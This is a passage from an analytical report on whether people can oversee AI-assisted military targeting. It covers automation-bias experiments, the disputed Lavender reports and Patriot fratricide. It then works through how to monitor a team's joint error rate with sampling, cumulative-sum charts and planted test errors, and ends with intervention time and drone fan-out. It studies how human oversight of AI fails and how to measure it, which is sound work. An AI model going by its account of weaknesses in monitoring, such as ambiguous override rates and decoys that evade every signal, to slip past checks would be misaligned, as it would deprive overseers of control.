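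People who knew least about AI switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge produces overconfidence, which more knowledge corrects. The measure is crude because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practicing, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable.

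In May 2025 the same researchers, with Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for sex, age, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

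Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they concede they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. They also answered three years later, after chatbots had made AI much more familiar. The statistical adjustment helps account for the difference in skill but can't fully account for the difference in timing.

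Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but the result also shows that an official description can influence a checker whether or not the description is accurate.

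People can also reject good advice, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Both groups appeared to do so in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. The public sample produced 1,592 trials, close to the 1,560 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted, so the count may include people who were right from the start and kept their answer. Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the airliner down.

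These experiments provide little evidence about how well people watch for rare failures. About half of the advice was wrong, the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a prompt appeared each time a decision was due. The survey also gave participants no chance to notice something the AI had failed to flag, so it could not measure errors of omission.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme for human control in each attack relies on software that can explain its suggestions, but explanations don't reliably help. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs made people question the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments on people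 working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

A useful explanation for a targeting analyst would probably be one he can test. If the software reports launch rails on the back of a truck, he can look for them in the video. A 94% confidence score alone gives him another reason to agree but nothing more to check.

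People who have to check everything may also become discouraged. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops didn't measure how many errors either approach caught, so they are better evidence about motivation than about accuracy.

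### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving him for bombing. Software called Lavender had marked these people as suspected militants. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war in Gaza, that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often checked only whether the target was a man.

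The Israeli military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to establish that an attack would be lawful.

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that the initial reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders demanded under their rules of engagement.

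Both sides agree that a system called Lavender exists and that intelligence staff used it. The 20 seconds, the 10% error rate and the 37,000 names remain allegations, and there seems to be no public record of the approvals that could settle the matter. If the officers' account is right, the checks were close to worthless, because confirming that a target is male doesn't show whether he is the right person. If the footnote is right, the problem was the level of certainty that commanders accepted, and giving officers more time would have made less difference.

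Abraham's sources also said the army approved Lavender's wide use after staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that is true, the army used a measurement of performance across many cases to justify checking each case less. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people marked by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

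### Training, rotation and better jobs

Armed forces can reply that most of these failures involved poorly prepared people in badly designed jobs. The West Point result gives some idea of how much preparation might help. In the earlier example, a targeting team makes 10,000 decisions with a machine that errs 500 times. If the operators accept 18.2% of the errors, 91 get through. If they accept 8.3%, about 42 do. With 95 wrong overrides in each case, the joint error rate falls from about 1.9% to 1.4%. This reduction would be worthwhile, but the estimate assumes that training explains the whole difference and that the cadets' alertness would last through months of routine work.

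Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half-hours of watching and rest stayed close to their first half-hour's performance. Without the rest, the share of signals missed rose by more than ten percentage points. A unit could do the same by adding a second operator and having the two take turns. Results from Parasuraman and his colleagues also support giving the monitor no other job.

Hawley complains that the Army rotates Patriot operators into other jobs before they become proficient. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to the operators' training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not made the training substantially longer. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley doesn't say how often, so it is impossible to tell how much the new training helped.

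The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley agrees that people must be able to overrule the system but doubts that even good training can make them dependable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon. He points to nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks as places where organisations sustain very high reliability. These organisations keep their people constantly wary of small errors, which he says Patriot units had not managed to do. A short course on automation bias should not be expected to achieve the same result.

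Better job design might also keep overseers motivated. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers. These sound sensible for a targeting cell too, but the workshops provide no figures for how much they would raise the catch rate.

### Reading trends

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a developer looks for drift across thousands. The framework explains how to divide this work but doesn't test whether people do either part well. No experiment described here tests how well people monitor trends, so one can only consider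 which of the older findings are likely to apply to that task.

The vigilance decrement should mostly not affect people who review monthly error rates. Mackworth's double step was visible only for a moment, but a monthly error rate stays on record, so a reviewer can read it when rested, recalculate it and show it to a colleague. The reviewer also doesn't have to decide within a minute, as the Patriot crew did. Pooling data helps too, because an error that one battery would meet every two and a half years might appear about every two weeks across 60 batteries.

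Complacency probably carries over to reading reports. An officer who has received 40 normal reports may only skim the next one, much as people stopped looking at gauges that seldom needed attention. If software compiles the report and highlights changes, he may also stop looking for anything it doesn't highlight. An armed force could reduce both risks by deciding in advance that a certain rise in errors triggers an investigation, regardless of the reader's judgment. Someone would still have to choose a sensible threshold and notice problems that the measure doesn't cover.

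Bainbridge's point about skill also applies to overseers. An overseer who has never worked in a targeting cell may see that overrides have halved without realising that analysts have stopped opening the source video. Overseers need enough practical experience to know which explanations for such a change are plausible.

Patriot's history suggests that people can see a trend and still fail to act on it. According to CBS News, a 1996 Pentagon report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s, and the official who oversaw testing from 1994 to 2001 said that crews would have shot down friendly planes if they had been firing real missiles. Hawley reports that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem but that the findings didn't reach operator training. The Defense Science Board found that many training exercises had also exposed the poor performance of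 the friend-or-foe signals, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

Even an attentive and experienced reader can't rely on the analysts' logs alone, because a fall in overrides can be mistaken for an improvement in the machine. The reader also needs outside evidence, such as planted test cases with known answers or later investigation of what was hit.

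## Can the team's performance be measured in the field?

An armed force can investigate the outcomes of only some of a team's decisions, because doing so takes investigators and time. Whether it can measure the team's joint error rate depends on how many decisions it has to investigate and whether the ones it can investigate resemble the rest.

### What a monitoring system needs

Measurement starts with a baseline, the joint error rate that real operators achieved with the machine in tests. In the field, software then logs what the machine produced and how the operator responded, including how long the operator took and whether they opened the source video. Investigators establish ground truth for a sample of these decisions. Somebody also has to set thresholds in advance and decide what happens when the figures cross them. At a first threshold, a second analyst might check every label, and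 at a higher one the unit might return to the previous version of the software.

Even a baseline for the team's performance is hard to get. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out that testers can run software through enormous numbers of cases but might at best get tens of people to take part. Many programmes assume that a person will fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check this assumption effectively, and they often ignore the possibility that the person will overrule a correct output. Helmer and colleagues add that a team can perform worse with a machine that is 95% reliable than with one that is 90% reliable, if people struggle to correct the first machine's errors. They also want armed forces to repeat the tests when the context of use changes, if necessary quickly and in the theatre of war.

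Civilian organisations have similar trouble. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants lacked trusted standards, agreed baselines and good ground truth, and had trouble detecting drift and collecting logs from systems spread over many computers. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report concentrates on generative AI, and it records what practitioners find difficult rather than how often monitoring fails. Still, a military programme can't expect to buy a proven method from industry.

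Rao and colleagues also identify a lack of research on feedback loops between people and AI. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in how people behave as they use a system. A targeting cell could have such a loop if developers train its next model on labels that analysts have accepted. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, about 1% of accepted labels are wrong when analysts catch 80% of the machine's errors, and 3.6% are wrong when they catch 30%. At the lower catch rate, the next model would learn from more than three times as many mistakes and might repeat them with confidence.

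### Signals worth watching

Most decisions will never be investigated, so overseers also need signals they can collect without knowing whether the decisions were correct. Each signal has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Source | Signal | Possible problem | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Input shift: images differ from those in the tests | The system is outside its operating envelope | A new camera or season that the model handles well |
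| Machine | Lower confidence scores | The model finds the images harder | More borderline cases, still labelled correctly |
| Machine | New types of error | A decoy or a faulty update | The unit is looking for different targets |
| Person | Lower override rate | Analysts have stopped checking | The machine has improved |
| Person | Faster responses | Analysts skip steps | Practice has made them quicker |
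| Person | Higher workload | Too little time for each case | A busy week |
| Person | Lower scores without the machine's help | Loss of skill | A harder set of practice cases |
| Interaction | More agreement when the machine is wrong | A lower catch rate | Unusually deceptive errors |
| Interaction | Failed handovers | People don't know the machine's state when they take over | A broken radio link |

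The signal closest to what overseers want to know is how often operators agree with the machine when it is wrong, but measuring this requires ground truth. The other signals mainly help overseers decide where to look, and tracking more of them produces more false alarms. If an armed force tracks 20 independent signals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that month.

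Average performance with a machine's help can hide what happens when the machine is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an experiment outside the military, separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. It used 122 items on which confidence was low, and the AI answered 76 of them incorrectly. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy well above their unassisted level when the AI was right, but brought no meaningful gain when the AI was wrong. People who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

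Overseers should also count wrong overrides separately. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that use the person's answer before any advice. The first is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to correct advice, and the second is how often a person who starts out right resists wrong advice. A targeting cell could measure both by having analysts label a small sample of videos before the software's boxes appear.

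The distinction matters when someone tries to fix a problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that explanations contrasting possible answers make people accept fewer wrong outputs but also reject more correct ones. In the example with a 5% machine error rate, raising the wrong-override rate from 1% to 2% causes 95 more errors in 10,000 decisions. The catch rate would have to rise by 19 percentage points to offset them.

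### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

In the earlier example, overrides fell from 495 to 245 per 10,000 decisions because analysts were catching fewer errors, and the joint error rate rose to 4.45%. Overrides could also fall by the same amount because the machine improved. If its error rate fell from 5% to about 1.84% and the analysts still caught 80% of its errors, they would correct 147 errors and override 98 correct outputs, for the same total of 245. The joint error rate would then fall to about 1.35%.

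An overseer who sees only the overrides can't tell these two teams apart, although one makes more than three times as many errors as the other. A larger log doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same ambiguous number.

The mistake becomes worse if headquarters treats the analyst's decision as the truth. In both cases, agreement between the machine and the analysts rises from 95.05% to 97.55%. A dashboard that counted agreement as accuracy would show an improvement, even if agreement rose only because the analysts had stopped checking.

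Headquarters should not set a target for overrides. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are under pressure to meet it. Analysts who know that too few overrides will trigger an inspection can reject some doubtful but harmless labels and accept the rest without checking them.

Response times can narrow down the explanations. If a proper check takes several minutes and most approvals take ten seconds, the better-machine explanation looks doubtful, though analysts may need only ten seconds for obvious cases. Settling the question requires finding out whether the decisions were right.

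### How many decisions to investigate

About 260 decisions with known truth are enough to tell a joint error rate of 4.45% from one of 1.95%, if the armed force accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the worse rate. The usual approximation for the sample size is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the baseline error rate and *p*₁ the worse one. The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₀ = 0.0195 and *p*₁ = 0.0445, the top of the fraction is about 0.401 and the bottom is 0.025, which gives 257.

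Errors come in whole numbers, so a practical rule needs slightly more cases. Reviewers could investigate 280 decisions and raise the alarm if they find ten or more errors. They would expect five or six errors at the baseline rate and twelve or thirteen at the worse rate.

This is a manageable number for a unit that makes hundreds of decisions a day, but several assumptions make it look smaller than it may be in practice:

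- The calculation treats the baseline as known exactly. If it comes from a test of the same size, the armed force needs about 610 decisions in the test and another 610 in the field.
- It treats decisions as independent, but one careless analyst's decisions tend to go wrong together. If 20 operators make 31 decisions each and each operator's results resemble one another even slightly (a correlation of 0.05), the 620 decisions are worth only about 250 independent ones.
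- It assumes the investigators are always right. If they misjudge 2% of cases in each direction, the apparent error rates become 3.9% and 6.3%, and the number needed rises to about 470.
- It looks for a large change. Detecting a rise from 1.95% to 2.5% takes about 4,300 decisions.

Reviewers can save effort by investigating only the outputs that operators accepted. Among these, the error rate in the example rises from about 1.05% to 3.6%, and about 165 cases are enough to detect the change. However, the reviewers would learn nothing about wrong overrides, which account for 95 of the attentive team's 195 errors. This could be serious in air defence, where wrongly rejecting a real threat can be as deadly as accepting a false one.

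A clean record is also less reassuring than it seems. As in tests before use, 300 cases without an error show with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1%, which still allows nearly 100 errors in 10,000 decisions.

### Detecting drift with a cumulative-sum chart

Waiting for 280 investigated decisions before testing them can delay an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting production lines, lets a reviewer add up evidence as it arrives. Small excesses that would look like bad luck in any one week accumulate if they continue.

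Suppose reviewers determine each week whether 50 randomly chosen decisions were correct. At the baseline error rate of 1.95% they expect about one error, and at 4.45% they expect about 2.2. They keep a running total. Each week they add the number of errors and subtract 1.5, a value between the two expected counts, and if the result is negative, they set it to zero. They raise the alarm when the total reaches 4. In this invented run, the error rate rises to 4.45% at the start of week 6.

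| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes in week 11, although no week has more than three errors. With these settings, the chart takes about six weeks on average to detect such a change and gives a false alarm about once every 150 weeks. A simpler rule, under which reviewers raise the alarm after four errors in any one week, would detect the change about as fast but give a false alarm about once every 61 weeks.

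Six weeks may be too long to wait for an alarm, because a cell that makes 1,000 decisions a week would make about 150 more errors than usual in that time. If investigators also need three weeks to establish what happened in each case, the alarm comes three weeks later and the extra errors reach about 225. Lowering the alarm level would bring the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

Reviewers can run the same kind of chart on input images or response times, which are available immediately. An alarm would mean that something had changed, but not necessarily that the team was making more errors. Because investigating decisions takes more work, reviewers might wait for an alarm and then investigate 200 recent ones at once.

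### Planted test cases

Airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. Because the software inserted the weapon, nobody needs to investigate what was in the bag to score the screener's answer. A targeting cell could do something similar by occasionally having its software label an ordinary truck as a rocket launcher and recording whether the analyst rejects the label.

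Planting errors is a very efficient way to estimate a catch rate, because every planted case tests whether the analyst can catch an error. In a random sample of decisions, the machine is usually right and there is nothing to catch. Seven planted errors are enough to tell a catch rate of 30% from one of 80%. If the analyst catches three or fewer, the supervisor investigates. An analyst who still catches 80% would trigger this rule about 3% of the time, and one who has slipped to 30% would trigger it 87% of the time. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 110 planted cases.

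The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the machine's real mistakes. If they are cruder, the analyst will score too well, and if they share some visual quirk, he may learn to recognise them. The enemy's next decoy may look like none of them. Frequent planting could also make people more careful, since they monitor better when a machine fails more often or less predictably. This would be useful in itself, but the measured catch rate may then not apply to a unit that receives no planted cases.

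Another danger in a weapon system is that somebody acts on a planted target. The software would have to withdraw the false label as soon as the analyst responds, and mark it so that it could never reach the people who order strikes. Even then, a force under attack may not want its analysts to spend time on planted targets. It could insert them into recorded video during quiet hours, but analysts who know they are watching a recording may check more carefully than usual.

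Alternatively, another person can judge some of the same cases without the machine's advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used this comparison for a legal task. It counted the cases in which reviewers with AI help followed a wrong recommendation while reviewers without help got the answer right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from bad advice. This contrasts with the results for low-confidence items in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, so a unit shouldn't use an experiment on a different task to estimate what share of the machine's mistakes its own team catches.

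*READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for businesses, treats the success rate of human review as either a quantity to measure or an explicit assumption. This is a sensible rule for targeting systems when that rate cannot be measured. An official could then see, for example, that a claimed joint error rate of 2% depended on an untested assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors.

### Crews that control several drones

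Planted labels work well for jobs made up of separate decisions. But a crew that controls several drones can fail in ways that don't show up in any single decision, for example when two operators each think the other is watching a drone. Measuring the crew's performance therefore involves looking at how people and machines coordinate.

*Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that forces made up of many different platforms need measures of teaming, coordination and readiness across all their people and machines. Commanders would use these measures to allocate resources and ensure that crews keep adequate control of the autonomy. Researchers from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the US Air Force Research Laboratory presented the paper at a NATO symposium in Amsterdam. NATO STO's summary of the symposium, *Meaningful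 Human Control in Information Warfare*, also calls for robust ways to evaluate meaningful human control. Both documents argue for developing such measures, but neither shows that a crew's readings can predict its mistakes.

IDA, a US defence research centre, has a framework for choosing what to measure. It separates a team's capabilities, the interactions between its members, and the outcome. In its example, a drone, a robot and a medic look for the most seriously injured survivors. An evaluator would ask what each can do, how they coordinate as the situation changes, and what they achieve. The separation is useful because a team can succeed through luck despite poor coordination, or fail despite good coordination because its drones' sensors are inadequate.

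Researchers have tried to measure some of this from physiological signs. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) proposes monitoring both each airman's workload and the communication within an air patrol. An overloaded pilot may neglect his part of a shared task or fail to pass on information, leaving the others less aware of the situation. Signs such as a faster heart rate might give a warning before this happens.

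*Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used a heart monitor, motion and muscle sensors, an eye tracker and microphones to estimate the workload of people supervising a simulated team of robots. The supervisors' tasks included watching lights and gauges. The workload values used to train the prediction came from a computer model of human performance rather than direct measurement. Sensors that predict these values well might still poorly predict when an operator will miss something.

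Evidence about the crew as a whole is even weaker. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* first looked for studies that measured a team's shared grasp of events from behaviour or bodily signals, and found only one that was suitable. Many researchers instead measure synchrony, which is how closely team members' heart rates or movements rise and fall together. *Physiological Synchrony Predict Task Performance and Negative Emotional State* describes earlier experiments in which more synchronised pairs performed better, including in a building-clearing exercise. Studies of teams whose members had different roles have found the opposite. Drone crews often have different roles, such as planner, operator and navigator, so an alarm triggered by low synchrony could go off when the crew is performing well.

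For now, an overseer might learn more from records of which drone each operator was attending to, how long a drone waited for an instruction, and whether both parties acknowledged a handover. The overseer would still need to compare these records with mission results, because a drone that waits ten minutes for an instruction may have had nothing to do.

### Deciding in advance what to log

A unit can't analyse a handover later if its software didn't record who was in charge. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding such problems at the design stage, when the system is still easy to change. Engineers chart the activities of the person and the machine side by side and mark every point where one passes information to the other. For each point, they go through a general list of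 failures, adapt the relevant ones to the system, and trace their causes and effects.

The list covers the user's intentions and the machine's behaviour. The user might rely on an output for a purpose the designers never intended, or ignore it. The machine might be inaccurate, err systematically, give different answers to the same input, change its answer when the input differs only slightly, misreport its confidence, or fail abruptly near the edge of its operating envelope. A single accuracy figure would not capture most of these distinctions.

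Larwood and colleagues present their example as an AI assistant for command and control, but the case they work through is an invented air-traffic aid. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, the AI recommends a place for it in the landing sequence, and the controller either accepts the recommendation or uses his own plan. In the real incident that inspired the case, in December 2023, a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency.

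The controller may not understand the AI's recommendation, perhaps because the data are unusual or because the recommended sequence keeps changing after small changes in the input. He might then ignore the AI or follow it without understanding it, so the same fault could push the override rate up or down. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, and by their own analysis an alarm would have to respond to both increases and decreases in acceptance.

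The method should help a military programme decide what to log. In this case, the software should record how often a recommendation changed before the controller decided, and how long the recommendation was on the screen. Larwood and colleagues don't test whether their method finds more failures than existing methods do. Analysts can also trace only the failures they think of, which might not include one caused by an enemy's new decoy.

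The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit covers the period after fielding. Its undated checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells programmes to keep testing whether the system meets its performance goals and whether its task and input data are still valid. They should also watch for drift, changes in the operational context, unforeseen uses, and human error, misuse and loss of skill. They need procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should add useful lessons to a shared repository and near misses to a separate incident repository.

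This is close to what supporters of continuous oversight want, since it includes the user as well as the software. The checklist also quotes a rule in Directive 3000.09 that an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if a variant differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the countermeasures expected from the enemy. Reviewers would therefore have to reconsider a variant that was due to face very different decoys. But the checklist sets no sample sizes or thresholds, and a programme could tick the item on loss of skill without deciding how to measure it. (Whether programmes do the work at all is a separate question.)

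### What war does to the data

After a strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in territory the enemy controls. Video can confirm that a missile hit a building without showing who was inside. Investigators can settle some cases, but the rest are probably not typical, because a target that was hard to identify before the strike is often hard to identify afterwards.

Unresolved cases can add more uncertainty than sampling error does. Suppose reviewers pick 260 decisions at random, establish the truth for 200 and find four errors. This looks like an error rate of 2%, close to the baseline. But the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1.5%, if all 60 unresolved decisions were right, to 25%, if all were wrong. If just ten were wrong, it is 5.4%, worse than the rate for the team whose analysts had stopped checking. Investigating more easy-to-resolve strikes wouldn't remove this uncertainty.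 Reviewers would do better to put extra effort into a few of the difficult cases, and to report the range of possible error rates along with the estimate.

Decisions not to strike are similarly hard to assess. If an analyst rejects a real launcher as a target, it may drive away and nobody will learn of the mistake. Strike investigations alone would therefore make a cautious team look better than it is.

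Broken links produce another biased sample. Without a link, the log survives only if the drone does, and a drone that strays from its zone may also be more likely to crash. The recovered logs would then make the fleet look too reliable. Overseers should at least count the missing logs and check whether they cluster in certain places or under one software version.

A good decoy can avoid triggering any automatic warning signal. The image looks like those in the tests, the model is confident, and the analyst agrees at his normal speed. If the decoy has fooled him too, neither the log nor a catch rate measured with planted errors will reveal the mistake. The first sign may be footage of the wreckage, unless the enemy removes the remains or stages a convincing explosion. This is a strong reason to keep investigating some decisions where the model was confident and the analyst agreed, though a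 reviewer with limited time will be drawn to the doubtful ones.

Secrecy makes the evidence harder to combine. A unit may hold the machine's outputs while an intelligence agency holds the information about what was really there, and the software company may have access to neither. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to monitor AI in a secure environment cut off from other networks. Analysing the data inside each network and sending only the results to headquarters is a partial solution.

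### One model in many units

When many units use the same model, a single weakness can affect all of them at once. Suppose 40 targeting cells each investigate 25 decisions a month. One cell would need more than ten months to collect 260 cases, and until then it might dismiss one or two errors a month as bad luck. Together, the cells would have 1,000 cases in the first month. Headquarters would expect about 20 errors at the baseline rate and about 45 at the worse one, so it could easily tell the two apart.

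Confirmation by a second unit is also less reliable when both units share a weakness. Suppose two cells each mistake a decoy for a launcher 5% of the time. If their methods are unrelated, both will be wrong about 0.25% of the time, but if they use the same model and it fails on the same features, both could be wrong nearly 5% of the time. A commander who treated the second report as independent confirmation would then underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 20.

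However, pooled figures can hide a problem in a single cell. If the rate in one of the 40 cells rises from 1.95% to 4.45% and the others don't change, the overall rate rises only to about 2.01%. Headquarters would need a chart for each cell as well as one for the whole force. With the settings used earlier, the 40 cell charts together would produce a false alarm about every four weeks, so headquarters would also need staff to investigate the alarms.

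The cells could send headquarters counts of decisions, investigations and errors without revealing individual targets. But if 40 cells each report one error, the total doesn't show whether 40 analysts made unrelated mistakes or one decoy fooled the model 40 times. To tell which happened, headquarters would also need the model version, the type of target and a description of what went wrong, the information that units and intelligence agencies are most reluctant to share.

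## Can anyone step in soon enough as autonomy grows?

Error counts from 40 targeting cells could reveal a faulty model within a month, but an operator may have only seconds to stop a particular attack. He has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and get his order to the machine in time to change the outcome.

### The time budget

Intervention works only if

link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding < time remaining before the effect

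The link delay covers both directions, from the machine's sensors to the operator's screen and from the operator's controls back to the machine. The time remaining ends at the last moment when an order to stop still works. For an unguided bomb, that moment is release, because nobody can stop it after that.

In a hypothetical case, a drone's software picks out a truck and will fire in 20 seconds. The link takes 2 seconds, and the operator needs 6 seconds to notice that the truck looks wrong, 10 to understand why and 5 to decide. The total is 23 seconds, so his order to stop arrives 3 seconds too late. He could not have prevented the strike, even though the log would record an operator at his post with a working stop button.

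A perfect link would save only 2 seconds. An alarm that cut noticing from 6 seconds to 2 would bring the total down to 19 seconds, which fits the budget on average. But if the total varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the operator is still too late in about 40% of attacks. Making the drone fly one more 30-second circuit before firing would help far more than the alarm, if the force can wait that long.

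Noticing and understanding are hard to speed up because the operator may have had nothing to do for hours. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses the standard three stages of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The drone's operator has to see the truck, realise that it is a civilian vehicle and foresee that the drone will attack it. One expert told Puscas that a sudden event after a quiet spell is difficult to make sense of "no matter how good the interface is".

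People pay less attention to reliable automation, so a more reliable machine could lengthen the 6-second and 10-second intervals in the example. If it also acts faster, the 20-second interval shrinks.

Displays can recover some of this time. Puscas reports suggestions that they should show which mode the system is in and how close it is to its limits, and should support the handover to manual control. An operator who sees a drone approaching its limit can start thinking before it gets there. A bad display can mislead operators, as Puscas says happened on the USS *Vincennes*, where an overly complex display gave the crew the impression that the Iranian airliner was descending towards them. Puscas also blames too much trust in the combat system, which is the opposite of Kahn and colleagues' account. On either account, more time with the same display might not have corrected the mistake.

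### How many machines one person can supervise

The time budget assumes that the operator is looking at the right machine. With several machines, he may be busy with another one when the clock starts. Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, linked to how long a robot stays active alone and how long the user spends on it. In its usual form,

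fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator has time to deal with three others while it flies alone. Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 90/30 + 1 = 4.

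Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, count the time a drone spends waiting for the operator as part of the interaction time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, fan-out falls to 90/45 + 1 = 3.

The waiting times came from a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including them cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators handled only exceptions, this kind of delay cut the prediction by 36%.

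Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected formula as an upper limit. In the example without waiting, each drone has a 120-second cycle, and four drones take up all of the operator's time. Other studies they cite found that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 75% of the time, so two may be a more realistic number.

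The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and work independently. In war, they may run into problems at the same time. If jamming affects all four drones at once, the last one waits 90 seconds while the operator deals with the other three.

The more serious omission for oversight is that "acceptable performance" may not include attacking the right target. A drone can fly smoothly and on schedule while heading for a school bus. It needs no attention according to the formula, so an operator who looks only at drones in difficulty may never look at it.

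An operator can direct many more machines by commanding them as a group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system in which the operator chooses a tactic for the mission and software assigns and coordinates the robots. If one 30-second command directs ten drones, the interaction time per drone is 3 seconds and fan-out rises to 31. But the operator spends those 3 seconds directing the drone, so he has no extra time to check what it is about to hit.

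*GURU* (2026) reports field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. The studies show that one person can direct a large swarm, but not that the same person could catch a single robot's mistake in time.

The number of machines can also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy fell below the level for the same swarm size without a change. The participants were members of the public, and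 real software could often flag a missing drone automatically. Still, a commander who gives an operator eight extra drones mid-mission should probably expect more mistakes at first.

### Limits that the machine enforces

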